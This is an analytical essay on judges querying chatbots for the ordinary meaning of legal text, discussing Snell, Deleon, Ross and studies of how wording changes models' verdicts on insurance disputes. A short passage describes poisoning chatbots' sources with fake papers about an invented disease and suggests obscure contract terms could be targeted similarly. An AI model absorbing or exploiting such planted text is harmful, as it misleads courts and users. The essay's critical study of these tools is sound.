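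Snell's brief had quoted Wikipedia's definition of landscaping as "any activity that modifies the visible features of an area of land". When Newsom asked the chatbots, ChatGPT's definition started with "the process of altering the visible features of an area of land", and Bard's included "modifying the visible features of an area of land". Newsom quotes all three but doesn't remark on the resemblance. Both models very likely trained on Wikipedia or on pages that copied it, though the resemblance could be a coincidence. If so, the chatbots gave Newsom back one of the published definitions that had left him stuck and led him to consult them. Their agreement would also add little, because both would be repeating the same source.

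People also often make mistakes when they write about words. Waldon and colleagues found a forum answer advising that a singular noun should always follow "any", which would rule out "I haven't eaten any blueberries". In Nvidia's public set of rated answers, a model offered "ring", "wing", "king" and "stung" as rhymes for "flung". The annotators gave this 3 out of 4 for helpfulness and 2 for correctness, although only "stung" rhymes. A few bad examples from two or three collections don't show that any particular answer about "landscaping" is wrong, and Waldon and colleagues accept that their search was limited. They also cite a comparison by the law professor Jonathan Choi, who found that the effect of tuning on answers about ordinary meaning depends on the question and on the family of models.

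Better evidence shows that a model's judgments about language can differ from its use of language. The linguists Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy, whose work Waldon and colleagues discuss, tested this for grammar. Models generally gave a higher probability to a grammatical sentence such as "Every child has studied" than to "Every child have studied". But when Hu and Levy asked the models whether a sentence was good English, the answers could be inconsistent with those probabilities.

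The same distinction applies to "landscaping". A researcher with access to a model's probabilities could look at either of these:

P("landscaping" | "They sank the trampoline into the lawn and sent us a bill for the")

P("Yes" | "Is installing an in-ground trampoline 'landscaping'?")

The upper probability measures how likely the model is to use the word in a passage about a sunken trampoline. The lower one measures how likely it is to answer yes to a question about the word. Both come from the same weights, but training doesn't force them to agree. Waldon and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a model that assigns a very low probability to the phrase "landscaping work such as installing recreational equipment" but still answers yes when a judge asks. Even then, the low probability might only mean that people seldom write about recreational equipment. As Waldon and colleagues point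 out, the fair comparison is with activities that people mention about as often.

Waldon and colleagues also think that models probably lack the abstract reasoning to work out patterns of usage from their training data and explain them. That was more plausible for the models of 2024 than it is for current ones. But better reasoning isn't enough, because a model without a search tool can't reread its training data, just as a fluent speaker can't replay every conversation in which she has heard the word "landscaping".

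People have the same limitation, but their judgments are direct evidence of what ordinary people understand, whereas a chatbot's answer matters only to the extent that it predicts those judgments. Newsom had no way of checking whether it did. He relied partly on the answers seeming sensible, but a sentence copied from an encyclopedia would have seemed sensible too. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) object in *Generative Misinterpretation* that supporters of these tools treat persuasive output as proof of a principled process.

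### Small changes to the question

Waldon and colleagues then tried to reverse the answers Newsom got. They used Ministral, a small open model from Mistral AI, and fixed its settings so that anyone could repeat the test. They first used Newsom's exact wording, and the model's answer was that installing an in-ground trampoline "can be considered a form of landscaping", though "hardscaping", the part of landscaping done with materials such as stone and concrete, would be more accurate.

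They then added "If not, what would you call it?" to the question. This time the model answered that the work is "not typically considered 'landscaping' in the traditional sense" and suggested alternatives such as "recreational structure installation".

The added sentence is not quite neutral, although Waldon and colleagues call it that. It mentions only one of the two possible answers and asks for help in filling it out, so a lawyer might well object to it as leading. Adding a matching question for the case where the answer is yes would have been fairer. Still, a careful judge could easily add the same sentence out of curiosity without realizing that it would affect the result.

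Their other example is less convincing. Newsom had asked for the ordinary meaning of "physically restrained", and Ministral's answer to his wording involved physical force or means. Waldon and colleagues asked instead "what kinds of meanings are associated with the phrase". The last of the six meanings the model listed was about feeling held back emotionally or psychologically. They see this as a contradiction, because physical contact or a barrier no longer seems necessary. But the new answer still began with physical means, and anyone who asks for several meanings should expect some marginal ones.

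They took a single answer to each question from one small model, and they present the exercise as a proof of concept. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tests changes of wording more systematically. A single answer can also make a small change look like a large one, because of a setting called temperature. When the software picks the next token, it first adjusts each probability p as follows, where T is the temperature and the sum covers all the possible tokens:

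p′ = p^(1/T) / Σ p^(1/T).

Suppose that a model is nearly undecided, with a probability of 0.55 for "Yes" and 0.45 for "No". Waldon and colleagues set the temperature to 0.1, which would raise the chance of "Yes" to

0.55¹⁰ / (0.55¹⁰ + 0.45¹⁰) ≈ 0.88.

If a change of wording swapped the two original probabilities, the answer would be "No" 88 per cent of the time instead. Ministral may have already given the two answers about trampolines nearly equal probabilities, in which case the added sentence only had to shift them slightly. The model would then be less erratic than it looks, but that wouldn't help a judge who sees only the printed answer.

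ChatGPT gives varying answers to the same question. In *LLM AIs as Tools for Empirical Textualism?*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, Lee and Egbert report asking it Newsom's trampoline question 100 times. It gave some version of yes 68 times and said 14 times that the work could be landscaping under certain conditions. The post counts the other 18 answers as essentially "no", but Lee and Egbert's draft article, as Waldon and colleagues quote it, describes them as "Could be, but not the traditional sense of 'landscaping'". By that description, ChatGPT never flatly denied that the work was landscaping.

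The variation matters either way. If two judges each asked once, and their answers fell into these groups at the same rates, the chance of their getting different kinds of answer would be

1 − (0.68² + 0.18² + 0.14²) ≈ 0.49.

Newsom therefore could not tell from a single query how consistently ChatGPT would give the same answer. Repeating the question and counting the answers, as he himself suggested, would have shown him.

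Lee and Egbert also told ChatGPT that its "yes" was incorrect and asked the question again. It then answered that landscaping "typically does not" include such a trampoline. Waldon and colleagues are right that this proves less, since no judge would report such an exchange in an opinion. The added "If not" is more worrying because it would look entirely proper in an opinion.

### What a corpus offers instead

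Lee and Egbert would have used a corpus, and they did so for this case. Reason's *Corpus Linguistics, LLM AIs, and the Future of Ordinary Meaning* outlines two searches. In the first, they examined whether people commonly limit "landscaping" to plants and appearance or extend it to other improvements. In the second, they checked whether people commonly use the word when talking about installing in-ground trampolines. They describe the results as "granular and nuanced", unlike a chatbot's bare conclusions.

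The general search is well suited to the question Newsom couldn't answer. If enough people call drainage work or a retaining wall "landscaping", the word can't be restricted to plants or to decoration, and a judge could read the sentences in which people use it that way.

The trampoline search has one clear advantage over Lee and Mouritsen's work on "carry", because it starts from the situation and looks for the word people choose to describe it. But few people write about sinking a trampoline into a lawn, and those who do will usually just say that they installed a trampoline. If "landscaping" rarely appeared in such passages, that would show little about whether the word applies, just as the rarity of "vehicle" in writing about aeroplanes shows little about whether an aeroplane is one. A positive result would be more informative. If many landscaping firms listed sunken trampolines among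 their landscaping services, that would be good evidence of how the trade uses the word, and perhaps of what a landscaper and his insurer would understand by it, but weaker evidence of how the general public uses it.

Lee and Egbert's main claim is that a corpus is transparent and gives replicable results. Their argument on this point is much stronger than the other side's. Newsom disclosed more than most judges do, but nobody can repeat what he did. Google had already replaced Bard by the time the court published his opinion. Waldon and colleagues list several other things that affect a commercial chatbot's answer, including hidden instructions, the temperature, the random number that starts the sampling and, by default in ChatGPT, the user's earlier conversations.

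Some of these problems affect only commercial products. Anyone can download an open model like Ministral, use the same settings and get the same answer. But repeating an answer doesn't verify it, and the other side still has no coded lines to dispute.

Newsom's points about cost and access are stronger. Lee and Egbert reply that corpora are also open to the public, but although anyone can run a search, reading the results takes hours. They concede, in Libertarian Guide's *Could LLM AI Technology Be Leveraged in Corpus Linguistic Analysis?*, that AI tools are more intuitive to use and process data faster than human coders, but they worry that this convenience makes people trust sensible-sounding answers too much. A judge who follows Newsom's advice to try several models and prompts many times would also lose much of the time saved, though this would probably still be faster than coding hundreds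 of lines by hand.

A chatbot, unlike a corpus, could take the context of a particular case into account. A judge could paste in the whole policy, the application and a description of the work, and ask how a reader would understand them together. Newsom instead asked about a word and an activity in isolation, and left out the ticked box that decided the case. Given the application, a capable model might well have pointed to that box. But it would then have been interpreting Snell's contract, and Newsom thinks chatbots are best at reporting what a word generally means. A judge who sticks to the general question, as he advises, uses the chatbot more or less as a dictionary with unknown editors and gives up most of the advantage of context.

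Waldon and colleagues would let judges use a chatbot to find arguments about meaning that they had overlooked. Bard's answer about the two definitions of landscaping was useful in this way, and a judge could assess the distinction without trusting Bard. Lee and Egbert would like to give corpus tools AI's speed and ease of use. A model could sort a few thousand sentences containing "landscaping" in minutes, and the lawyers on both sides could then check the results against the sentences.

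## Repeated queries in Deleon and the split court in Ross

In *Snell*, Judge Newsom suggested repeating a chatbot query and comparing the answers. He tried this later in 2024 in *Deleon*, a robbery case. In 2025, judges on another court used ChatGPT in *Ross* to argue about what is common knowledge, which is easy to confuse with the ordinary meaning of words.

### A gun pointed across a counter

Joseph Deleon asked a convenience store cashier for cigarettes, handed over $10, and pulled out a handgun when the register opened. The cashier gave him the money and, when Deleon signalled for more, gave him $40 worth of postage stamps. The encounter took about a minute, and nothing in the record shows that Deleon touched the cashier.

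Under the federal Sentencing Guidelines, a judge starts from a base level for the offence and adds levels for aggravating facts. Robbery starts at 20 and goes up by two "if any person was physically restrained" to help the robber commit the crime or escape. The trial judge added the two levels because the gun had kept the cashier where he stood. Deleon replied that this reasoning would cover almost every armed robbery, and that he was already serving seven extra years for brandishing the gun.

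In *United States v. Deleon* (2024), the Eleventh Circuit upheld the sentence because its earlier decisions required it to. The official commentary describes forcible restraint "such as by being tied, bound, or locked up". In 1994 the court treated these as examples only, and held that robbers physically restrain people by leaving them no alternative but to comply. In 2013 it applied that test to a man who only pretended to have a gun. A three-judge panel must follow earlier panels until the full court or the Supreme Court overrules them, even if it thinks they missed an argument.

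All three judges in *Deleon* thought the earlier decisions were wrong. Judge Rosenbaum, joined by Judge Abudu, looked up "restrain," which means to restrict or confine, and "physically," which means with regard to the body, as separate words. She reasoned that a pointed gun acts on the victim's mind, and that counting it as physical restraint would leave the word "physically" with no purpose. At least five other federal appeals courts also required more than a pointed gun and an order. Newsom agreed with her, so the chatbots he consulted could not have affected the result.

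Newsom turned to language models because, as far as he knew, no reputable dictionary defined the whole phrase. Joining the definitions of separate words can go badly wrong. For example, "white noise" does not mean shouting that is white in colour. Newsom thought that Rosenbaum's method worked well enough for "physically restrained", but that models could help with phrases whose meaning goes beyond the meanings of their separate words.

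Newsom's examples don't show much of a gap in dictionaries, which generally have entries for expressions like "white noise". Most of the phrases they leave out can be understood from the separate words. Judges can also search a corpus for whole phrases, as Lee did with "discharge a firearm" and Thapar did with "results in". Newsom's point is strongest for phrases that are too new or specialised for a dictionary and too rare for a corpus, but a model's training data may not include many examples of those either.

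### Thirty answers to one question

Newsom first asked ChatGPT, "What is the ordinary meaning of 'physically restrained'?" ChatGPT described limiting someone's movement with physical force or a device. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, gave a similar answer. When he asked Claude again, he got a slightly different answer, which worried him because a printed dictionary's definition doesn't change within seconds.

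On 9 August 2024 he therefore asked three free chatbots the same question ten times each. He opened a new chat every time because he had realised that his first question to Claude might have affected its answer to the second. An appendix to his opinion contains all thirty answers.

| Model | What all ten answers shared | What varied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (ChatGPT) | Physical force, means or barriers | Length, by a sentence or two |
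| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Physical force, and a mention of law enforcement | Number and choice of examples |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | An identical opening sentence | Examples and layout |

Newsom found a "common core" in the answers: physical restraint requires tangible force, applied through bodily contact or some object. This matched both Rosenbaum's reading and Newsom's own.

The common core of the answers is less informative than it looks, because Newsom had asked about being "physically" restrained. Answers that mention "physical force" or "physical means" partly repeat his question. The dispute was about whether a pointed gun is a physical means, and none of the thirty answers mentions a gun or a threat. A prosecutor could argue that a gun is one of the "devices" that many of them list. Only Claude's last answer distinguishes physical restraint from verbal commands, which was the distinction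 that mattered. One of Newsom's clerks obtained an extra answer from OpenAI's paid service with the temperature set to zero. It also excluded "verbal commands or psychological tactics", so it supports Newsom better than most of the thirty do.

He considered the differences between the answers minor, and for Deleon's case they were. But only four of Claude's ten answers list blocking someone's path as a form of physical restraint. By Rosenbaum's account, one appeals court had upheld the extra levels for robbers who pointed guns and blocked a victim's path, while another had refused them although one of the robbers stood by the exit. A judge with a case like that could get a helpful example from Claude or not, depending on which answer it gave. Whether a variation is minor depends on the facts of the case, which Newsom's question left out.

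Finding a common core in thirty paragraphs also takes judgment, much like sorting concordance lines. Newsom compared the paragraphs himself, knowing which answer he favoured, although anyone can check his work against his appendix. Yes-or-no answers would have been easier to count.

### What the repetition measured

Newsom came to see the variation as "a virtue rather than a vice". One reason was that companies build in some randomness so that people who want ideas or drafts don't get the same text every time. The other was that ordinary speakers vary too. If he could ask every speaker of American English what the phrase means, he would get many slightly different answers with a common core, and he took that core to be the ordinary meaning.

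Querying a chatbot repeatedly is not much like surveying people. People's answers differ because they have had different experiences of the language, while a chatbot's differ because software draws repeatedly from one model's probabilities, which may not match the spread of views among people. When Engel and McAdams asked GPT-3.5 about vehicles, its yes-or-no answers varied far less than the public's. Newsom was sure that people in the street would not repeat an answer word for word, yet all ten Gemini answers in his appendix begin with the same sentence, about a person whose "freedom of movement is restricted by another person or object".

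Repetition does show how consistently a model answers a particular question, and ten runs are enough for a rough idea. If all ten agree on some point, the 95 per cent upper limit for the share of answers that would disagree is

1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26.

So up to about a quarter of further answers could still differ. After 100 unanimous runs, the limit would be about 3 per cent.

More runs can't show what would happen if the question were worded differently. Suppose that a model answers only yes or no, and count each yes as 1 and each no as 0. The total variation in its answers then has two parts:

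Var(answer) = E[Var(answer | wording)] + Var(E[answer | wording]).

The first part is the average variation among answers to the same wording, and the second is the variation between wordings. If two equally fair wordings get a yes 90 per cent and 10 per cent of the time, the first part is 0.09 and the second is 0.16. A judge who repeats only one of the questions will see about nine in ten answers agree and miss the larger source of variation. Newsom used a single wording throughout, and work reported by Schneider (2025) found that changing the format of a question can change a model's conclusion.

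Using three companies' models was a better precaution than running one of them thirty times, since a quirk in one company's tuning might not appear in the others. But, as with the two definitions of "landscaping", the models' answers may match partly because the models were trained on the same web pages.

Repetition also cannot show that an answer is accurate. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high is consistent. For this reason, Stein et al. (2026) treat reliability and validity as separate problems in *Generative Misinterpretation*. To test validity, Newsom would have needed outside evidence, such as a survey asking people whether Deleon's cashier was physically restrained. He had Rosenbaum's dictionaries, which agreed with the chatbots, but the chatbots may have learned from dictionary definitions.

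### The dog in the hot car

On 4 September 2023, Niya Ross left her dog Cinnamon in a parked car and was gone for about an hour and twenty minutes. The temperature in Washington reached 98 degrees Fahrenheit (37 °C) that day. All four windows were open three to five inches. A passer-by heard barking and called for help, and firefighters freed the dog less than halfway through Ross's absence. An animal control officer testified that Cinnamon "looked fine", but that a longer stay "could definitely have been fatal". A judge sitting without a jury convicted Ross of animal cruelty for failing to give the dog proper protection from the weather.

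In *Ross v. United States* (2025), the D.C. Court of Appeals reversed the conviction by two votes to one. Judge Shanker, writing for the majority, noted that nobody had measured the temperature inside the car and no witness had reported symptoms of heat distress. The government said it was common knowledge that a dog would suffer in those conditions. Shanker replied that common sense can help a court draw inferences from evidence but can't replace missing evidence, especially when shade and open windows might have kept the car cooler.

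Judge Deahl thought a reasonable judge could easily have found Ross guilty. He argued that the video showed very little shade, and that anyone who has opened a car door on a hot day knows how hot it gets inside. To test his sense of what was obvious, he asked ChatGPT whether it was harmful to leave a dog in a car for that long, in that heat, with the windows down a few inches. It answered that this was "very harmful". His three law clerks ran the same query, and each got an answer that began with "Yes".

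He also asked about an older case, in which the court had reversed a conviction for leaving a German shepherd outside for about five hours at 25 degrees Fahrenheit (−4 °C). This time ChatGPT responded that the answer depended on several factors, including the dog's coat and health. Deahl thought the two answers matched the legal results he favoured. The comparison is more useful than the first query alone because it shows that ChatGPT's answers didn't go against every owner he described.

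The majority responded by asking ChatGPT about a car from an earlier case. In that case, the court had held that the evidence did not prove that a clean, working 2002 Dodge Intrepid was worth at least $1,000 about ten years later. ChatGPT estimated its value in 2012 at $3,000 to $5,000. The majority suggested that if the chatbot's confidence was a guide to what a court could find without further proof, then the earlier decision was wrong.

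Deahl then rephrased the majority's question, asking whether the car was worth more than $1,000 "beyond a reasonable doubt". By his account, ChatGPT now answered that this was likely but depended on factors such as mileage and condition. When he added the same standard to the question about the dog, the answer was still yes. Each side had found a reasonable wording that supported its view. Deahl's was closer to the legal question, but it asked ChatGPT to apply a standard of proof that even judges find hard to explain.

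### Common knowledge and word meaning

None of the judges treated ChatGPT as a reliable guide to common knowledge. Deahl said it was "definitely not" a good proxy, since it could identify element 41 as niobium, which few people can do. He claimed only that something is more likely to be common knowledge if it is true. The majority shared his doubts but disagreed with him about what ChatGPT's confident answer added to the case.

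ChatGPT's answer added very little, because the question was about dogs. A vet could say whether a hot car harms a dog, and a survey could show whether most people know that it does. Nobody in *Ross* asked ChatGPT what "protection from the weather" means in English. A chatbot could be right about the danger without showing that the public knows about it, and neither answer would define the words of the statute.

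The difference also affects how strong a popular belief is as evidence. If nearly all English speakers use "vehicle" to include buses, then the word includes buses in ordinary English, because usage gives a word its meaning. But nearly everyone could believe that thick fur makes a dog hotter and still be wrong. The court's majority cited an American Kennel Club page saying that some thick coats help keep dogs cool.

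Courts also handle the two kinds of question differently. Lee defended his search in *Rasabout* on the ground that the meaning of a statute is a question of law. That defence doesn't cover the temperature in Ross's car, which was a fact the prosecution had to prove. ChatGPT's answer to Deahl included the claim that a car can pass 120 degrees "in just a matter of minutes", and Ross's lawyer had no witness to question about it. The majority faced a similar complaint because it cited web pages about shade and fur, but it said that it was not relying on them and that testing at trial might have proved them wrong.

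### Judge Howard's concerns

Judge Howard joined the majority and wrote separately about the use of AI in court. He approved of his colleagues' queries because they had used ChatGPT to think harder about the case rather than to decide it. He was concerned about what a judge might reveal while using such a tool.

Howard imagined a judge who asks a chatbot to summarise the briefs before the court has announced which judges will hear the case. If the company keeps the data, the upload could reveal that the judge is on the panel. Uploading a draft opinion could expose the court's reasoning before the decision, and an unredacted file could expose a child's name. Howard also warned about bias, and thought that ignorance of the technology would be a poor defence for a judge whose code of conduct requires competence. Tools with strong privacy protection could remove some of these dangers, and he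 noted that companies had begun to announce versions for governments.

His concern about confidentiality raises a problem for Newsom's proposal. A judge who pastes in the whole contract and the evidence to give the model context has to trust the model's company with that material.

### Later responses from the courts

In *Chaudhry v. Thorsen*, decided in March 2026, a federal trial court in Illinois dealt with chatbot evidence submitted by a party. According to Colorado Lawyer's *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts* (2026), the defendants were sued for defamation over statements suggesting that a teacher was grooming a student. They submitted a chatbot's answer to show that "groomer" could have an innocent meaning, such as a man on his wedding day, a servant in a royal household or someone who looks after animals.

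The court found that the word's only obvious meaning was someone who builds trust with a child or vulnerable person to exploit them. It added that the defendants' use of AI was not a proper one "as envisioned by Judge Newsom". They had listed possible senses of the word and ignored the sentence it appeared in, which a lawyer can do just as easily with a dictionary. The ruling therefore leaves open how the court would treat a better query. Because a party had offered the evidence, the other side could challenge it.

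Newsom's complaints about dictionaries have influenced at least one judge who chose a different solution. In a 2025 discrimination case, a federal trial court in New Mexico quoted his remark that dictionaries left something to be desired, then consulted Wikipedia and Urban Dictionary about "gringo" and "guero". Those sources have obvious faults, but the parties can read the same entries as the judge.

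Newsom has since refined his position. In a *Yale Law Journal* article published in May 2026, he and his chief law clerk, Alana Frederick, distinguish the ordinary meaning of words from people's ordinary understanding of them in context. According to Colorado Lawyer's summary, they argue that readers bring unstated assumptions to a text and that models may help to show what those assumptions are. One of their examples is whether a train company that requires tickets for animals would want one for each snail in a teacher's basket. Asking how people understand words in context is better than asking for an isolated definition, but by that standard the question Newsom asked in both cases looks too narrow. A model asked for "the ordinary meaning" of two words is likely to give a dictionary definition rather than explain how a reader would understand the sentencing rule.

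### Giving the parties a chance to answer

Neither Newsom nor Deahl reports giving the parties a chance to comment on his queries before publishing them. The majority in *Rasabout* had objected to Lee's corpus search on the same ground. One could reply that judges consult dictionaries without asking permission, and that Newsom and Deahl were writing only for themselves, in opinions that bind nobody. Deahl said he would have wanted to explore the dangers of AI more fully if his opinion had been precedential.

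Those replies are enough for a concurrence that doesn't affect the outcome, but not for a vote that decides the case. The losing party can look up the same dictionary definition, but a chatbot may give it a different answer. Before ruling, the court could show both sides its work, as it could with a corpus search, and let them propose other wordings for the chatbot queries. These steps matter most when the answer would help to convict someone. The chatbots favoured the defendant in *Deleon*, but ChatGPT supported upholding a conviction in *Ross*.

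Judges also may not discuss a pending case privately with outsiders, though the American Bar Association's model code of judicial conduct lets them take advice from a disinterested legal expert if they notify the parties and let them respond. A chatbot isn't a person, and asking it for a definition is more like opening a reference book than calling a professor. It becomes more like calling a professor when a judge describes the facts and asks who should win. The same code bars judges from investigating the facts of a case themselves, including online, which makes Deahl's question about the dog harder to defend than Newsom's about a phrase. Consulting a chatbot would be even harder to defend if its maker were a party to the case.

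### Who chooses the prompt

In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen (2025) expect "LLM shopping" for a favourable model or wording to replace dictionary shopping. The exchange about the Dodge shows how this can happen without bad faith, since both sides published their questions and could defend them.

The locked prompt on Kruse's website is a partial solution. Pruss and Allen accept that one fixed method would make judges more consistent, but they object that it would only move the choices to whoever wrote the prompt and to the engineers who trained the model. That is true, but making the choices before a dispute arises is still an improvement, because nobody then knows which side they will help. The parties could also test a locked prompt against surveys on other words, which they can't do with a question that a judge makes up for one case.

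A locked prompt doesn't stop people from tampering with the text a model draws on. Colorado Lawyer describes a scientist who invented a disease called bixonimania and put two fake papers about it online, after which several chatbots treated it as real. An invented word is the easiest target because there is no genuine text about it. Shifting the meaning of "landscaping" would take far more fake text, but an obscure trade term in a contract might take less.

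### Meaning by opinion poll

Pruss and Allen's main argument is that even if a model could predict the public's reading of a text very accurately, a judge shouldn't adopt that reading as the reason for a decision.

Their argument begins with what ordinary meaning is. Textualists often describe it as what a reasonable reader would understand, but this reader is a construct whom no researcher could interview. Someone has to decide what the reader knows and which context counts. In *Bostock*, committed textualists disagreed about whether attitudes to homosexuality in 1964 helped explain what the statute meant or distracted from its words, and no survey or model could have settled that disagreement.

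A judge could avoid these choices by asking the public the final question directly, such as whether a girl who cycled into a playground broke the rule against vehicles. Pruss and Allen say that the judge would be abandoning the job. The U.S. Constitution gives courts the task of deciding cases, and a judge who hands the decision to a poll has no more decided the case than one who flips a coin. A chatbot that predicts the poll would have the same defect, plus any biases its makers had built in.

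The argument is convincing against handing over the decision, but Newsom doesn't propose that. Pruss and Allen reply that his method sometimes comes close to it, and they cite *Deleon*. But *Deleon* is a poor example, because Newsom asked only for a general definition, applied it himself, and then voted to uphold the sentence even though he thought the definition supported the opposite result.

The comparison with a coin toss is also unfair to polls, because a good survey, unlike a coin toss, is evidence of whether the people bound by a law could tell what it prohibited. If fair notice is a reason for following ordinary meaning, judges have to care about how actual readers understand the text, even if they then ask whether that understanding is reasonable. A judge who learns that 90 per cent of people wouldn't call Deleon's cashier physically restrained has learned something relevant, but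 still has to decide whether the commentary, the precedents or the purpose of the rule outweighs it.

Pruss and Allen make a stronger argument when they question the claim that chatbots make interpretation more democratic. Newsom says that models draw on ordinary people's language and that ordinary people can use them. But the people whose text trained the model never voted on the phrase "physically restrained", and most were writing about something else. The legislature's authority comes from elections. A prediction of how the public would read a statute may help a court follow what the legislature enacted, but it has no democratic authority of its own.

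## Insurance disputes as a test of language models

The thirty answers Judge Newsom collected in *Deleon* showed that three chatbots were fairly consistent when he repeated one question. But he never changed the wording or compared the answers with those of ordinary readers. Insurance disputes suit both tests because policies contain short definitions that customers are supposed to understand, and each dispute raises a yes-or-no question about whether the policy covers a loss.

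*Prompting from the bench* is the most systematic test of wording. Abhishek Purushothama, Junghyun Min, Brandon Waldon and Nathan Schneider first posted it in October 2025 and revised it in May 2026. They also published their code and results. Waldon and Schneider had already co-written the critique of Newsom's method, so they came to the experiment as sceptics.

### A bath full of paint

The team used 138 scenarios from an earlier study, in which Waldon and other colleagues had adapted the terms of real insurance policies. More than 1,300 native English speakers in the United States had read short stories about a policyholder's loss and answered that the policy covered it, that it didn't, or that they couldn't decide. Each scenario had about 30 judgments.

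In one of them, Belinda has home insurance against "Escape of Water", which the policy defines as damage from water that flows suddenly and unexpectedly "from an internal source". The policy gives burst pipes and faulty appliances as examples. Belinda is a sculptor, and she fills her upstairs bath with paint to dip her sculptures in. The bath cracks, and the paint seeps through the floor and damages her walls. Only 17 per cent of people thought the policy covered the damage.

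To get a model's verdict, the team ended the prompt with the words "Final answer is:" and looked at the probabilities for the next token. They added up the probabilities of "yes", "Yes" and "YES", did the same for "no", and took the difference:

Δ = P(covered) − P(not covered).

A Δ of 1 means the model is certain to answer that the policy covers the loss, and −1 means it is certain to answer that the policy does not. For Belinda, GPT-4's Δ was 0.85. If almost all the probability went to some form of "yes" or "no", the probabilities were about 0.92 for "yes" and 0.07 for "no".

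Purushothama and colleagues present this as a drastic failure, and it is one as a prediction of what people think. But the prompt also told the model to consider "just how 'internal source' would be understood by ordinary speakers", a phrase the team had added to the original story. An upstairs bath is plainly an internal source. Most people probably rejected the claim because paint isn't water, which has nothing to do with the meaning of "internal source". GPT-4 may therefore have understood the phrase correctly but given a different answer from most people because the prompt directed it to the wrong part of the definition. A judge who asks a chatbot only about the phrase the lawyers are arguing over could misdirect it in the same way.

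### Nine forms of one question

The team asked 15 models about every scenario in nine ways, for a total of 2,070 model-scenario pairs. The table shows the nine forms of the question for Belinda's case. Its last column gives the share of all pairs in which that form's verdict differed from the majority of the nine.

| Question | Answer that means "covered" | Against the majority (%) |
|---|---|---|
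| Is Belinda covered, yes or no? | Yes | 9 |
| Is Belinda covered, no or yes? | Yes | 13 |
| Is Belinda not covered, yes or no? | No | 24 |
| Do you agree that she is covered? | Yes | 24 |
| Do you agree that she is not covered? | No | 50 |
| Do you disagree that she is covered? | No | 61 |
| Do you disagree that she is not covered? | Yes | 44 |
| A. She is covered. B. She is not covered. | A | 39 |
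| A. She is not covered. B. She is covered. | B | 24 |

All nine forms produced the same verdict in only 9 of the 2,070 pairs.

That number makes the better models look worse than they were, because some of the 15 models gave answers that hardly depended on the scenario. A model that answers "yes" to every yes-or-no question and "A" to every choice of options would, by the table's coding, find Belinda covered in five forms and not covered in four. The smallest instruction-tuned Llama model, from Meta, split five to four on 129 of the 138 scenarios. Even in the plain yes-or-no form, six of the 15 models, which the team compares to stopped clocks, gave the same verdict for at least 127 scenarios.

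GPT-4 was much more consistent. Its nine verdicts were unanimous for only 5 scenarios, but in another 63 only one form produced a different verdict, and in 57 two forms did. Picking one of the nine forms at random would have produced GPT-4's minority verdict about 18 per cent of the time. That rate is still high for a tool that might decide who pays for a ruined house, but the verdicts were far from random.

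Some forms of the question are also hard for people. The team concedes this about "Do you disagree that she is not covered?", which a judge is unlikely to type. This form also shifted GPT-4's probabilities furthest from the plain question, so it may account for many of those 63 single dissents.

"Is Belinda not covered?" has a different problem. The team counts "no" as meaning that she is covered, but an English speaker who answers "no" may well mean "no, she isn't". A study of ordinary meaning should probably not have assumed that the answer has only one reading. The people in the earlier study answered only a plain question, so there is no way to tell how consistent they would have been across all nine.

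These explanations account for only part of the inconsistency. When the team left out the four forms that most often went against the majority, the other five still agreed in only a third of cases, although those five include the ambiguous "not covered" question. Listing "covered" first also produced a minority verdict much more often than listing it second, though the order of options A and B should not confuse a competent reader.

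### Rewriting the whole dispute

The nine forms keep the policy and the story the same, but the law professor Jonathan Choi varied the whole text in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025). He used five contract disputes from *Generative Interpretation* (2024), where Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman had argued that language models were already good enough to help courts read many contracts. Arbel and Hoffman had tried 20 machine-written paraphrases. Choi had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 for each dispute and measured how the relative probability of the two possible answers changed. Purushothama and colleagues report that he found considerable sensitivity to wording across models and training methods.

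Paraphrases can change the meaning of a question, especially when a model writes 10,000 of them and nobody reads them all. Purushothama and colleagues note that some of Choi's paraphrases change the wording substantially, so part of the variation may be a reasonable response to a different question. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) also objects that Choi reports how widely the probabilities spread but not how often the verdict flips. For example, a model whose probability of "covered" ranges from 0.55 to 0.95 is very sensitive to wording but always favours the same side, while one that ranges from 0.47 to 0.53 varies little but can flip often. The nine-form experiment does count flips, so this objection doesn't apply to it.

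One of the disputes Arbel and Hoffman discuss shows how a model's answer can flip. A couple's prenuptial agreement measured the length of the marriage up to when either spouse filed for divorce. The wife filed, withdrew the filing, and filed again several years later, and millions of dollars depended on which date counted. Arbel and Hoffman put the question to an OpenAI model and looked at the probabilities for the word before "filing" in its answer. "Second" had a probability of about 95 per cent, more than 100 times that of "first".

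Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein reran this for *Generative Misinterpretation*. OpenAI had withdrawn the original model, and in its recommended replacement "first" was more than twice as likely as "second". The result also depended on how the model's sentence started. If it began "The … filing", "first" was twice as likely, but if it began "The date of the … filing", "second" was five times as likely. When they offered the two dates as options, the model chose option A about 91 per cent of the time, whichever date that was.

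That last result came from GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 seemed less sensitive to the order of the options. More strangely, swapping the spouses' names changed GPT-4 Turbo's answers. It immediately chose the second filing 18 per cent of the time when Jennie filed for divorce and Mark paid, and 49 per cent of the time when they swapped roles. Most of the difference was in how often the model gave a noncommittal answer, but the names shouldn't affect that either.

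### How closely the models matched people

A model could be perfectly consistent and still misjudge what people think, so Purushothama and colleagues also compared each model's Δ with the share of people who said that the policy covered the loss. They drew the straight line that best predicted that share and calculated

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)².

Here y is the actual share for a scenario, ŷ is the line's prediction and ȳ is the average share. An R² of 1 means the line predicts every scenario exactly, and 0 means it does no better than guessing the average every time.

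GPT-4 had the highest R², at 0.60, in the plain yes-or-no form. The largest instruction-tuned Llama reached 0.52, and no other model got above 0.27 in any form. The slope and cut-off the team reports for GPT-4 imply a line of roughly

ŷ = 0.57 + 0.26Δ.

The line predicts that about 31 per cent of people would say the policy covered a loss when GPT-4 was certain it did not, and about 83 per cent when GPT-4 was certain it did. GPT-4's certainty therefore greatly overstated how much people agreed. For Belinda, the line predicts 79 per cent, but the actual figure was 17 per cent.

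The team then used the cut-off to predict which side most people took, and was right for 83 per cent of the scenarios. Always answering "covered" would have been right for 61 per cent. The 83 per cent figure slightly overstates the method's accuracy, because the team set the cut-off using the same human answers it was trying to predict, which a judge would not have in a new dispute.

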